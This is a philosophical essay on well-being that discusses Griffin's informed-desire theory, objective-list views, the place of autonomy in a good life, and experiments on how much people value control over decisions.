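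The case would be more convincing if Griffin had ruled out that the man enjoys the attention, because enjoyment is good on almost anyone's theory, including Griffin's. His version of Rawls's grass counter does rule out enjoyment. This man accepts that nobody cares how many blades there are and that the information is useless. He also admits that counting is terribly boring and that he could be doing something more fun. Stopping him might make him anxious, but everyone agrees that anxiety is bad, so the example isn't meant to test whether preventing it is good for him. Griffin cannot see how the man's life is better merely because he wanted to count the grass and has counted it.

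Griffin does not expect more information to remove such a desire, and he concludes that facts and logic alone are too weak a test. In *Well-Being*, as Skelton quotes it, an informed desire is one "formed by appreciation of the nature of its object". Forming one requires freedom from logical error, the relevant facts (though not necessarily all the facts), and "insight and subtle, perspicuous concepts".

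Griffin requires the subject to appreciate a fact, whereas Brandt requires the subject only to register it. Someone can know a symphony's key, length and orchestration and still not appreciate the music. More facts of the same kind would not help, but a friend who said "listen to what the cellos do here" might. Because Griffin requires appreciation rather than omniscience, he can do without the adviser who has lived every possible life. But he needs some way to distinguish appreciating a thing from merely reacting to it, and most of the difficulties in his account come from having to make that distinction.

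Bruckner, in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that satisfying an odd desire like the grass counter's does make a life go better, as long as the person could say, if asked, what is desirable about its object. He takes this condition from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man who said that he loved the order and quiet of counting would meet it. Griffin's man, who finds counting tedious and pointless, might have nothing to say, in which case the two philosophers may agree about him. But Bruckner's standard for an explanation is minimal, though the person has to meet it himself, whereas Griffin requires the thing desired to be recognisably good in a human life.

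### Strength without intensity

If stronger desires count for more, a desire theorist has to say what makes a desire strong. Griffin rejects two ordinary answers, felt intensity and power to produce action. Suppose one guest passionately wants the last piece of cake, while another, brought up to be discreet, says only that she might quite like it. Both may be reporting their feelings accurately, but we can't tell from their reports who would benefit more, because upbringing largely determines how intensely people feel their desires. Strength can't mean power to produce action either, because when two desires conflict, people don't reliably act on the one whose fulfilment would do them more good.

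His own answer in 1986 was that one desire is stronger than another when it stands higher in "an ordering that reflects appreciation of the nature of the objects of desire", as Skelton quotes it. In the earlier notation, where v(x) is how good outcome x is for a person:

v(x) > v(y) if and only if x stands above y in the ordering that the person would form with a proper appreciation of both.

This avoids some of the worst results of adding up felt desires. On Griffin's account, the man with the allergy has to rank an evening's cherry pie against a night's sickness by what each is like, so the strength of his craving doesn't move the pie up the ranking. It is also hard to see why someone who appreciated what an injection of Parfit's addictive drug was like, with no pleasure in it, would rank it above going without the addiction, however much she longed for it each morning.

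An ordering does not show how much better one thing is than another, which a utilitarian needs to know to add up benefits. Griffin thinks measurement requires only that there can be more or less prudential value, not that all other values convert into a master value such as pleasure. That is enough to rank outcomes, and perhaps to say that one person would gain a lot and another only a little, but it is not obviously enough to calculate totals. Griffin later lost confidence in such totals. Skelton reports that in *Value Judgement* (1996) Griffin rejected a form of utilitarianism in which moral rules are chosen by their long-run effects on well-being, because such calculation "is beyond us".

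### Do people want things because they are valuable?

The formula with the two orderings doesn't explain whether a thing stands high because it is good for the person, or is good for her because it stands high. *Against the Taste Model* names these two directions of explanation, which earlier divided Aristotle from Spinoza. On the perception model, things are "desired because valuable", so people first judge something to be good and then want it. On the taste model, things are "valuable because desired", so people's biology and psychology lead them to want certain things, which thereby acquire value. A preference for one thing over another is derivative on the perception model, since it follows a judgement about which is better. On the taste model it is basic, and the person just wants one more than the other.

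According to Griffin, Hume applied the taste model to every kind of value, while Kant kept it for happiness but not for morality. Kant thought morality had to come from reason because what makes people happy varies with their inclinations, which depend on accidents such as their biology, their parents and the era they were born into. Griffin finds the same division in Rawls, who describes a person planning her life as finding out what she really wants and how intensely she wants it. Griffin thinks many philosophers now accept this division without much argument. He agrees that the taste model fails for morality, but he also doubts that it works for prudence.

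This account works well enough for fruit. Someone likes both apples and pears but prefers pears, so eating a pear is worth more to her. It would be odd to say that she wants pears because she perceives in them more of some property, better taste. Her liking them more explains most of their extra value. Another person may prefer apples without having missed anything. Griffin adds that some tastes are open to criticism, because people can lack discrimination or experience or fail to pay attention, but a preference for pears is not one of them.

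Accomplishment is Griffin's main case on the other side. He imagines a carefree person who has never thought of doing anything in particular with his life. This person meets someone whose accomplishments seem to make her life satisfying in a way that his is not, and he begins to wonder whether he would like that too. But he has to work out what the value in her life is. Griffin thinks we see it best by imagining having wasted one's life, and he uses "accomplishment" for what such a life lacks. It is different from success in reaching goals, since some people reach every goal they set themselves and enjoy only the winning. It is also different from doing something difficult, since swallowing more goldfish than anyone else would set a record without giving a person's life any substance. Developing and using a skill is usually satisfying, but it isn't quite the same thing either.

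Here understanding matters far more than taste. Griffin thinks the man notices that a life can have weight or be a waste, and that to see it in those terms is already to be drawn to the one and repelled by the other. So although the man seems to discover a value that was there before he wanted it, as the perception model suggests, he does not first notice a neutral fact and then acquire a desire. Someone could list everything a person made and how hard it was to make, and still leave out whether it amounted to an accomplishment. Griffin therefore gives neither desire nor value general priority. Desire explains most of the value of pears, while accomplishment is desired mostly because of its value, and many cases mix the two differently. He is inclined to place the truth somewhere between the two models, but claims only to have shown that it lies outside the taste model.

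Enoch had asked why anyone should improve the desires that are supposed to make things good. Griffin can now answer that there is something for a better desire to get right. A defender of the taste model, who cannot give that answer, can reply that most people, as a matter of psychology, come to hate the thought of a wasted life, and that this reaction feels like insight because nearly everyone shares it.

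Griffin's best reply comes in his discussion of Simon Blackburn, who wanted to explain how tastes can improve without supposing that they track independent values. Blackburn takes from Hume a young man who prefers Ovid's love poetry and an older man who prefers the wisdom of Tacitus. He thinks each should take the other's sensibility seriously, and both may develop a wider one and find the two writers equally good. Griffin asks what happens if their attitudes don't change, or change in different directions, and why a change would be an improvement. He applies this to a man who lives for the pleasures of the senses and meets someone trying to understand God and free will. Perhaps the best attitude combines the two, but something has to show that it is the best, and in what proportion to combine them. Griffin thinks only a better response to the things themselves can show this. That seems right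 as a criticism of Blackburn, but it doesn't prove that there are independent values, because a defender of the taste model could accept that some changes make a person's taste neither better nor worse.

### Could something be good for one person only?

Griffin claims that to see something as good for a person, we have to see it as an instance of something that is good in any normal human life. He rejects the view that a person can make a thing good for herself by adopting it as an aim. Some philosophers infer this view from the fact that playing the piano or climbing mountains seems valuable only to those who have taken it up. Griffin's counterexample is wanting to walk home without once stepping on a line in the pavement. The wish does not make this valuable. The walk might be fun or relieve his boredom, and failing might mildly annoy him. But anyone can recognise fun and relief from boredom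 as good, and they account for whatever value the walk has.

He supports this with an argument about language. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words have meaning only within shared practices, which depend on shared human purposes and interests. Donald Davidson argued that we cannot interpret what other people say without assuming that we share many basic beliefs and values with them. If they are right, we could not recognise someone as a person while supposing that she cared about nothing we care about.

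But this shows at most that some basic values must be common, as Griffin admits. Many people have no word or concept like "accomplishment", and some reject the idea when they hear it, yet we can understand them perfectly well. So he adds a further claim, that the notion of prudential value itself requires a good to make sense as part of human life in general. He says this seems right to him, and it is plausible in the pavement example, but it does not follow from anything in Wittgenstein or Davidson. We could share most of our values with a woman, understand her completely, and still find that one thing was good for her and for no one else.

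### The list, and how people differ

Griffin thinks that reflection of this kind leads to a general profile of what makes a human life good. The version in the 1991 paper has five entries:

- accomplishment;
- the components of a properly human existence, which are autonomy, liberty and a minimum of material provision;
- understanding, at least of some basic personal and metaphysical matters;
- enjoyment;
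- close personal relations.

This is almost the list that Hooker gives as an objective-list theorist. Griffin does not mind if readers disagree with some of the details, but he is firm that whatever belongs on the list belongs there for everybody. Individuals differ in whether, how and how much they can realise each value. An exuberant person can enjoy life a great deal and a depressed person very little, but enjoyment is good for both. Some people become so anxious when they try to make something of themselves that the attempt isn't worth it. Griffin thinks accomplishment is still valuable for them, but that it conflicts with another value that most people can have alongside it. He says much the same of people whom autonomy makes anxious.

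The general profile lists enjoyment as a good but leaves out individual tastes, which also enter the account through what each person enjoys. To find out whether one person enjoys wine more than another, we have to know something about their palates and their general capacity for enjoyment. Because the account depends so much on particular facts about a person, it is less rigid than a bare list of five goods suggests.

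Utilitarians also need to compare the lives of different people, and the profile lets them do so. Harsanyi and several others had proposed that a judge imagine being in each person's position, with that person's outlook, and see which position he prefers. Griffin tries this on Socrates, who struggles to understand things and often fails, and the Fool, who enjoys each day's pleasures. The judge will choose to be whichever of the two shares his tastes. To be impartial, he would have to put aside his own tastes and attitudes, but on the taste model he would then have no basis for preferring either position.

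Harsanyi replied that anyone with Socrates's biology and history would have Socrates's preferences, so all fully informed judges would assign his life the same utility. Griffin points out that this is a psychological estimate of how strongly Socrates wants things, and no longer anybody's preference between the two lives. By itself, the estimate does not show how well Socrates's life is going.

Griffin's judge instead uses the general profile, what he knows about the causes of human behaviour, and information about the two individuals to judge how well each life goes. He need not know what it is like to be Socrates, and Griffin thinks it takes no great imagination to see that short-term pleasures are not the way to do best. Griffin also thinks the preferences of Mill's competent judges carry authority because the judges have thought about the values involved, which makes their preferences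 evidence of which life is better.

The method is easiest to apply where the list already largely settles which life is better, as it does with Socrates and the Fool. It is less help with the woman who could become a nun or a war reporter. Both lives offer accomplishment, understanding and close relations of some kind, and the choice depends on what she in particular would make of them. Griffin accepts that very different lives can be equally good, so he may not expect an answer.

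### An objective list after all?

Skelton argues that Griffin's account resembles the objective lists Griffin rejected. As he describes it, Griffin rejected them because they were insensitive to individuals: on such a view, the best life has the greatest sum of objective goods, whatever the person's tastes or capacities. But a person might simply have no interest in accomplishment, and not because she is anxious about it. Griffin's answer in *Well-Being*, as Skelton quotes it, is that "anyone who fails to recognize it as valuable lacks understanding". He also thought that a life with only one or two of the goods, however much of them it had, would not be the best life. Skelton objects that Griffin arbitrarily lets individual differences determine the balance among the goods in a life but not which goods are on the list.

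"Arbitrary" is a little harsh, because Griffin has a reason for the difference. He thinks that something can be a prudential value only if it is intelligible as a good for people generally, whereas capacities plainly vary. But he asserted this claim about prudential values without deriving it from the argument about language. And if he is entitled to adjust the balance for each person, so is an objective-list theorist, who can say that a depressed person should not chase enjoyment whatever they have to give up for it. The complaint of insensitivity would then apply to both of them or to neither.

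The answer about understanding has a further weakness. Griffin defines accomplishment partly by its giving a life weight, and he says that no neutral description will pick it out, so anyone who fully grasps the concept sees something valuable in it. But the unmoved woman doubts whether the things other people point to, such as writing a novel or building a business, count as accomplishments in this sense, or whether her life is a waste without them. She can doubt this while fully understanding what they mean by "accomplishment".

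Sugden has a similar doubt about the people who make such judgements. He remarks in Times Higher Education that people without a sense of purpose are unlikely to become well-known moral philosophers, but that it is harder to be confident that their lives are going badly as a result. He also discusses John Skorupski's view that enjoying a perfect omelette is superior in quality to enjoying a packet of crisps, and that all good judges can see this. Sugden now prefers the omelette too, but as a young teenager he would have preferred the crisps, and enjoyed them more than he can now enjoy an omelette. Skorupski would say that he has gained discernment, but Sugden suspects that he has mainly lost some zest for life. Griffin could treat crisps as a matter of taste, like pears. He cannot treat accomplishment that way, and there it is harder to dismiss the suspicion that experienced judges are reporting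 their own temperament.

In the volume that Sugden was reviewing, Railton suggests that standards of value are real, but that each belongs to a group of people with certain typical desires. Gourmets would be mistaken to rate crisps above omelettes, but teenagers may have another standard, and there is no further standpoint from which to judge which is better. On this view, the unmoved woman may lack only the desires that typically go with valuing accomplishment, without misunderstanding anything. Sugden finds this account much more attractive, and for food it probably is. But it deprives utilitarians of the common scale on which Griffin compared Socrates with the Fool.

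### What is left for desire to do

Sumner (2000), in *Something in Between*, is unpersuaded by Griffin's desire account for a different reason. He thinks desire theories in general involve a "disengagement" from the person whose life it is. A person's desire can come true without her ever experiencing it, as when a novelist wants lasting fame and gets it after her death. A person can also experience what she wanted and be disappointed. Sumner prefers a happiness theory that lies between desire theories and mental-state views.

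In *Sumner on welfare*, Sobel (1998) answers an earlier version of Sumner's criticism, that informed preferences fail to connect what people expect with what they later experience. Sobel replies that defenders of informed preferences have long required a person to truly appreciate a thing before her preference for it counts as informed. This is Griffin's requirement, and it helps with disappointment, since someone who appreciated what fame was like would be less likely to find it hollow. It does not help with the dead novelist, who may have appreciated perfectly what fame was like but never had any while she was alive. In her case, the two sides disagree about whether well-being has to be something a person experiences.

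Griffin raised a more damaging objection to his own view. If a desire counts only when the person properly appreciates its object, the appreciation alone may explain why getting the object benefits them. In the 1991 paper he asks what part desire still has in this improved taste model that it would not have in the perception model. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy he concedes that a stiffer test "makes the mere occurrence of desire much less important" and the nature of the object much more important.

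Griffin can say that desire still has a role, because being drawn to accomplishment is part of seeing it as important. But then nobody can fully appreciate accomplishment without wanting it. Whenever someone doesn't want it, Griffin will conclude that she hasn't fully appreciated it, so no one's lack of desire could ever show that an item doesn't belong on the list. For the unmoved woman, his view has the same implication as Hooker's, that accomplishment is good for her whether she wants it or not. Griffin keeps a connection with Railton's thought that a person's good must be able to attract her, but he does so by making the attraction part of understanding the good. His account therefore offers little to people who wanted that thought to protect individuals from other people's lists.

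Griffin seems to have accepted this conclusion. The chapter on the good life in his *Value Judgement* (1996) has sections on two models of value judgement, which of them to accept, a general profile of prudential values, and individual differences. *Practical, modest morality*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, reports that he counts beliefs about prudential values among a core of highly reliable beliefs, from which people can begin to correct their other ethical beliefs. The review's example moves from the fact that pain hurts to the norm of avoiding pain, and then to the wrongness of cruelty. It is hard to think of a more reliable belief about what is good for people than that pain is bad for them. The belief that everyone needs accomplishment is much less secure, and the pain example does not justify including it in the same core.

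Two years later, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that we could say well-being "consists in having good things", and that we could list them. He added that such a list has the advantage of excluding the flourishing of people in the twenty-fifth century, which comes under none of its headings, without appealing to desire or bringing back the experience requirement. This is tidier than asking which desires "enter our lives". But it works only if the people compiling the list already know what does and does not improve a life, which desires were once supposed to help them find out.

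### How wrong a person can be

On this account a person can hardly be wrong to prefer pears, but she can be wrong about how much she would enjoy something she has not tried, such as a wine. Someone who knew both her and wine might predict this better than she could. She can also misjudge what matters in her life as a whole. She might know all the relevant facts, reason without error, stay content and never change her mind, and still fail to see something good that her life lacked. Griffin's attention-seeker, for example, had the facts for fifteen years but learned nothing that mattered from them.

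The same standard applies to everyone else, and Griffin does not think it is easy to meet. He suspects that some important values have no established name yet, so onlookers may be missing things too. They may also know the list of values but misjudge the person. Griffin would tell the recluse that close relations are good for him, and that if he sees no value in them he is failing to understand something. But if company makes the recluse anxious enough, Griffin can also agree with what the recluse may have been saying, that the best life open to him is one spent mostly alone.

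## Is choosing for oneself part of a good life, or only a means to one?

Suppose the recluse is right that the best life open to him is one spent mostly alone. He might live in a remote cottage because he chose to, or because his sister sold his flat and moved him there. Suppose also that the two lives are otherwise the same, including his books and his contentment. If the life he chose is better for him, choosing is itself part of his well-being. If the two lives are equally good for him, choosing benefits him only through what it usually brings, such as a home that suits him.

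This is Hooker's two-lives test applied to autonomy. We keep the outcome fixed and change only who chose it. In symbols:

W = v(x) + a·c

Here W is how well a person's life goes overall, and v(x) is how good outcome x is for him, leaving aside who chose it. The term c is 1 if he chose x and 0 if someone else did, and a is what choosing is worth to him. If x is the same in both cases, the life in which he chose it and the life in which someone else did differ by exactly a. A hedonist will say that a is zero.

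If a is greater than zero, a person can be better off with a worse outcome that he chose himself. Suppose the cottage is worth 70 to the recluse and choosing is worth 10, so he gets 80 if he chooses to move there. His sister wants him to live in the village. If the village is worth 76 to him and she moves him there against his will, he is worse off, although the village is the better place for him to live. If the village is worth 85, he is better off when she decides. He is better off choosing the cottage for himself only if the village is better by less than a. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a on such a scale.

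The pleasures and pains of choosing are part of the outcome, so they belong in v(x). The recluse's pride in having found the cottage counts there, and so does any sleep he lost over the decision. It is therefore easy to overestimate a, because in ordinary life a man whose sister had moved him would be furious with her, and for the test we must imagine him without any resentment. Hooker thinks the more autonomous life is better even when the other goods in the two lives are equal. One might object that this comparison is impossible, because a life with more autonomy will always contain more of some other good too. Hooker replies that autonomy also leads to missed pleasures, ruined friendships and failed projects, so the other goods can be equal.

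Hooker is right that we can describe two such lives without contradiction, but it is less clear that autonomy is why we prefer one to the other. Most of us have learned from experience that people hate having their lives arranged for them, and we may not be able to set that aside when we compare the two. Hedonists can treat our reaction as a useful habit of mind, as they did with the experience machine.

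Another difficulty is that c combines several things. On Hooker's definition, a person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options and her choices reflect values that she has considered at least once. That allows for degrees, so c should be able to take values between 0 and 1. A person can also decide for himself without having other options. Suppose the sister would have blocked any move except the one to the cottage, but the recluse never finds out because he picks the cottage. *Autonomy and Options*, an essay on how much choice a good life needs, discusses a similar case and holds that a person who learned the truth would judge that his choice had lacked something significant. Perhaps he would, but he seems to have lost much less than if his sister had simply moved him. He thought the matter over and acted on his own reasons, which is probably most of what people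 value about choosing.

### Autonomy as an ingredient

Mill called the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". In it, he comes close to applying the fixed-outcome test. He grants that someone who lets others choose his plan of life might still follow a good path and avoid harm, then asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also says that a person's own way of laying out his existence is the best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself.

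Much of the chapter, however, defends individuality by its effects. Mill argues that judgement improves with use, that people differ too much for one plan of life to suit everybody, and that everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living. These considerations all belong in v(x), so someone who thinks that a is zero can accept all three. Even Mill's question about comparative worth is ambiguous. *Autonomy and Options* distinguishes autonomy as a component of well-being from autonomy as a personal excellence, which might make someone more admirable without making her life go better for her. Mill's question sounds more like one about excellence.

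Thomas Hurka's "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) raises the same doubt. Someone who picks one life out of ten brings it about that she leads that life and that she does not lead the other nine. Someone with only one life open to her brings about less, even if she gladly leads the same life. Hurka concludes that the chooser realises more agency. But he is a perfectionist, who holds that the good life consists in developing what is central to human nature. A utilitarian who uses his argument has to add that being more of an agent is good for the agent, which is nearly what the argument was supposed to show.

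Griffin does make the claim about well-being, since he thinks autonomy is good for everybody, including people it makes anxious. In the formula, their anxiety lowers v(x) but does not change a. Suppose a job is worth 70 to an anxious woman if her family chooses it for her. Choosing it herself would add 10, but the sleepless nights would subtract 25, leaving her with 55. She is therefore better off letting her family choose, even though autonomy is good for her.

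One could say instead that a is zero for her. To tell the two descriptions apart, we can ask whether it would be better for her to choose if a pill took away the anxiety and changed nothing else. Griffin has to say that it would, which seems plausible for someone who wishes she could cope with such decisions but less obvious for someone who has never minded leaving them to her family. In either case, her family has the same reason to find her a job.

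Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the value of autonomy depends on what there is to choose. In his best-known example, a man trapped in a pit has enough to eat but can decide only trivial things, such as whether to sleep now or a little later. He makes plenty of choices, but he isn't shaping his life. Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of worthwhile things, and that a bad life is worse for having been autonomously chosen. On his view, choosing for herself makes a woman's life better if she chooses to be a doctor and worse if she chooses to be a swindler. *Autonomy and Options* agrees that the real value of the options matters, but allows that a person can realise autonomy even in choosing something worthless, provided that she thinks it worthwhile and her will is her own.

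Raz gives another reason to doubt that a is the same for everyone. He argues that where people are expected to find their own work and their own partners, nobody can prosper without being autonomous. This allows for societies where people live well with much less choice. Griffin would say that autonomy is good in those societies too, and that their members are missing something. Raz's claim is easier to defend, but much of it could be true even if a were zero everywhere, because someone who cannot make decisions will do badly where so much depends on them.

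People usually want to run their own lives, so a theorist who counts both fulfilled desires and autonomy might count the same thing twice. *Autonomy and Options* says that valuing autonomy can increase the benefit a person gets from it, but that she benefits even if she does not care about it. One could write this as

W = v(x) + (a + b)·c

where b is the extra benefit to someone who values choosing, and is zero for anyone who does not. There is no double counting here, as long as v(x) leaves out her desire to choose. The mistake would be to find a figure for a by asking how badly people want to choose, and then add it to a v(x) that already includes the fulfilment of that desire. On a pure desire theory there is no separate a at all. Choosing benefits the people who want to choose, in proportion to how much they want it, and does nothing for the rest.

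Counting autonomy as an ingredient of a good life makes overriding a choice harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, as in the example where the village was worth 85. A utilitarian must also weigh the recluse's 10 units against benefits to other people. If three neighbours would each gain 5 from having him in the village, moving him there could raise the total even if it made him worse off.

The ingredient view can even support paternalism for the sake of autonomy itself. Suppose a woman with 30 years left to live is about to join a sect that will make all her later decisions for her. If she joins by her own choice, she runs her own life this year but never again. If her family stops her, she loses this year's autonomy but runs her own life for the other 29. If each year of autonomy counts equally and everything else is equal, stopping her seems to make her life go better.

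One way out is to say that a life is autonomous if the person autonomously chose to live it, which would give her all thirty units for joining. *Autonomy and Options* rejects this, citing polygamous marriage among Mormons in the nineteenth century. Mill compared such marriages to chains, yet he believed the women entered them freely. If the free choice at the start were enough, there would be no loss to count in the years that followed, when they had little say over anything. The rejection seems right, because the woman in the sect surely loses something in those years. But the account also has to leave room for ordinary marriages and other binding commitments, through which people often shape their lives.

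The tally of 29 to 1 also undercounts the decision to join, which may be the most important one she ever makes and should count for far more than a year of small ones. If it is worth 40 units, joining has the higher total. And a woman whose family has stopped her once will know that they may do it again, so she does not fully control her remaining years. These corrections weaken the case for stopping her but do not remove it, and they depend on weights that nobody has a clear way to set. Even if stopping her clearly benefited her, that would not establish that her family has a right to intervene.

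### Autonomy as a condition

Ronald Dworkin thought it a mistake to treat a person's approval as something that merely adds to the value of her life. In lectures published in 1990 and later included in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argued that nothing contributes to the value of a person's life unless she endorses it. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. His example is a misanthrope whom many people love, but who thinks their love worthless. Dworkin denies that the love makes the misanthrope's own life much better. In its strictest form, the constraint replaces addition with multiplication:

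W = e·v(x)

where e is 1 if the person endorses x and 0 if she does not. If the recluse will never see any point in living among neighbours, then moving him to the village gives him nothing, whether it would otherwise be worth 76 or 760. An ingredient worth 10 could never give him that much protection.

But a person can endorse a thing without choosing it. If his sister moves him to the cottage and he is glad to be there, e is 1 and he gets the full 70, just as if he had chosen it. So on Dworkin's view, who chose makes no difference in the fixed-outcome test as long as the person endorses the result. The constraint explains why forcing good things on people so often fails to benefit them, but it does not show that choosing is part of a good life.

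The constraint also seems too strict. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. If Kafka thought his writing worthless, on this view it did not make his life better, though most people would count it a great achievement. Dworkin could reply that Kafka endorsed the activity of writing, if not the results, since he gave up so much else for it. A reply is harder to find for goods like freedom from pain. A man who thinks he deserves his toothache is still better off without it. A theorist might apply the constraint only to goods such as religion, work and friendship, where the person's own attitude is a large part of the good.

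For a utilitarian, the constraint changes which benefits count, and usually favours giving people things they already see the point of. But it also gives planners a reason to change what people endorse. If the village is worth 85 and the cottage 70, the sister should move the recluse to the village and then get him to like it. Dworkin ruled out the worst versions of this, such as brainwashing, by requiring that endorsement be genuine. Sumner puts a similar condition on a person's satisfaction with her life. These conditions bring autonomy back into the account as a test of whose approval counts, even if it adds no value of its own.

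### Autonomy as a claim to respect

Many people think that a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would clearly be best for her. *Autonomy and Options* sets this view aside because it does not depend on autonomy being good for the patient. Stephen Darwall defends the view by distinguishing care from respect. Someone who cares about the patient wants what is good for her, and treats her wishes as relevant mainly because fulfilling them may benefit her. Someone who respects her accepts that she has the authority to decide what happens to her body, and so regards her refusal as a reason in itself to withhold treatment.

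On this view autonomy restricts what others may do to raise W, and need not be included in W itself. Whether the village would be worth 85 or 850 to the recluse, his sister would have no right to move him there. A utilitarian has to defend any right by its effects, and so can accept this right to decide only as a rule, to be revised if its effects turn out to be bad. Someone who holds this view and also thinks autonomy is part of a good life will say that the sister both deprives her brother of something good and wrongs him, and that the wrong does not depend on how much he lost.

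A consequentialist can also give people authority over what goes into the sum. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. A person may well prefer to save the forest without thinking this would be better for her than the career boost. But if morality counts only her well-being, it gives weight on her behalf to the career boost, which she cares about less.

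Preference theorists could reply that whatever she prefers is better for her because she prefers it. Sobel argues that this makes clear-headed self-sacrifice impossible, because nobody could knowingly prefer an option that was worse for herself. The view also penalises people for caring about others. Suppose two sisters have equal claims on a family fund, and one is selfish while the other mostly wants her sister to be happy. If satisfying each sister's preferences counts as her own good, the selfish sister's happiness gets the full weight of her own claim and most of the weight of her sister's.

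Sobel's autonomy principle lets each person, once informed, decide which of her concerns will carry the weight she is due. She must understand how this weight will combine with everyone else's. The generous sister, knowing that the selfish one already counts in her own right, might then keep some weight for herself. The principle replaces v with whatever each person wants promoted for her sake. It does not imply that deciding makes her life go better, and it does not add a to anyone's total.

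This is an attractive answer to the complaint that utilitarians look after people in ways they never asked for, but it gives nobody a veto. If the opposing considerations are strong enough, the forest will be lost, and the recluse's cottage might be too. Because the principle is based on informed preferences, it can also overrule what a person actually says. And a utilitarian who adopts it to respect people's wishes gives up part of his theory, the claim that well-being is all that matters.

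### What people will pay to decide

Most people would be unwilling to let someone else choose whom they marry, and some philosophers treat this as evidence that autonomy is valuable in itself. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* examines that argument through the case of a healthy person who could delegate such a choice, with other things equal. It is hard to get anyone to believe that other things are equal. A woman who refuses to let an expert pick her husband may simply doubt that the expert knows what she likes. Economists have tried to remove this doubt by using small decisions with known payoffs.

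Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people play a game in pairs. One player held the right to make a decision that affected both players' earnings, and could keep it or hand it to her partner. She stated the minimum effort he would have to put in for her to prefer letting him decide. At that minimum, keeping the right and delegating it should be equally attractive to her, and each amounts to a lottery with known prizes and chances. The experimenters later had the same people put a cash value on those lotteries with no decision right attached. If a participant valued the lottery from delegating at 12 and the lottery from keeping control at 10, she must have treated control itself as worth 2.

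This is close to the fixed-outcome test, with the lotteries standing in for v(x). Bartling and colleagues report that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights could earn them. When economists repeated the experiment in France and Japan, neither a taste for power nor a wish for independence explained the result. That is a problem for using the result to support Mill, because Mill had independence in mind.

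In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They were separately asked how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about expected money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, but the participants did so in 64.9 per cent. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. At that rate, someone who gave her partner a 70 per cent chance of being right would still bet on herself if she put her own chance at about 60 to 64 per cent.

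Asking about beliefs matters because overconfidence could produce the same pattern. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, from 2012, participants were 20 per cent more likely to choose control than people who maximised their payoffs and had accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34 per cent of it could only be due to a preference for control.

However, the quiz does not vary who chooses. Participants choose their bet whether they bet on themselves or on their partner. A participant who pays to bet on herself wants her earnings to depend on her own answer, which is closer to wanting to carry out a task than to wanting to choose it. The decision-rights game comes closer to testing autonomy, though even there the participant decides whether to delegate.

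Neither experiment shows that control is part of well-being. When the economists call the value of control "intrinsic", they mean only that the money at stake does not explain it. People may pay for control because they enjoy it, or because they would feel worse about losing money through a partner's mistake than through their own. A hedonist can count these feelings in v(x) and leave a at zero. People may also pay out of habit and get no benefit. A desire theorist will say that getting control benefits someone who wants it for its own sake, but that conclusion comes from the desire theory, since the experiments show only that she wants control.

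### When choosing changes how people feel

A larger problem for these methods is that they can only measure people's choices when people are choosing for themselves. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, illustrate this with an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Suppose there is $10, and the guilt of taking it all would be as bad for her as losing $8. She gets the equivalent of $2 if she takes everything, $5 if she splits the money equally, and $10 if someone else gives her all of it without asking her.

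So Norma always splits the money. Asking whether she would like someone else to decide does not help, because if she picks a person who will certainly give her everything, she is responsible for the result and feels just as guilty. An observer who goes by her choices will conclude that she would be worse off if somebody gave her the $10, even though that would suit her best.

Let X be the set of options a person has and x the one she takes, and suppose that her choices fit a utility function U(X, x). They will fit U(X, x) + k(X) equally well, whatever k is, because k adds the same amount to every option in the set and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Choices within a set of options therefore cannot show whether she is better off having that set or another. Nor can they reveal the a in the fixed-outcome formula, because when someone chooses for herself, c is 1 for every option she has, so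 a cancels out. As Bernheim and colleagues point out, nobody can choose to have no autonomy. Someone who gives up options has decided to do so, and her decision does not show how she would feel if a government took them away.

They respond by combining choices with reports of feelings. In their online experiment on dividing money between two people, participants reported what they expected to feel under each option, such as guilt. They then used participants' choices to work out how much weight each feeling carried. This let them compare the same division when the participant chose it and when a computer did.

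On this measure, participants were better off when the computer chose. This was true for every division, as long as they did not learn what the alternative had been, and the difference was larger when the division was less equal. Someone who chooses to share equally may therefore be better off if a computer gives her the larger share, as Norma would be. Just knowing that a more profitable option existed also made people worse off.

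This seems to contradict the experiments in which people paid for control, but dividing money with a stranger is unusually likely to make people feel tempted or guilty. In Bernheim and colleagues' surveys about other decisions, people expected to benefit more from schemes to improve their own behaviour, such as penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early, if taking part was voluntary. The surveys also showed that people put off important decisions about money, health and work because thinking about them is unpleasant. How choosing feels evidently depends a great deal on what the choice is about.

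We can't tell from any of these results what a is. Bernheim and colleagues score each situation by the feelings it produces, weighted by how much people care about them, so two situations that feel the same get the same score regardless of who made the choice. Their method can improve our estimate of v(x) by including the guilt, pride and worry that come with deciding. But we stipulated that the recluse has the same feelings whether he or his sister chose his cottage, so the method would count him as equally well off either way. A hedonist will think this is correct, while Hooker will think it leaves something out.

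## Does a person's own assessment settle how well their life is going?

If the recluse is perfectly content in his cottage, whoever chose it, it seems presumptuous to tell him that his life is going badly. Sumner (1996) builds his theory of well-being on this thought in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, arguing that well-being is authentic happiness. A person is happy, in his sense, when she is satisfied with her life as she experiences it. Her happiness is authentic when it is informed, meaning that it does not rest on false beliefs about her life, and autonomous, meaning that she judges her life by her own standards.

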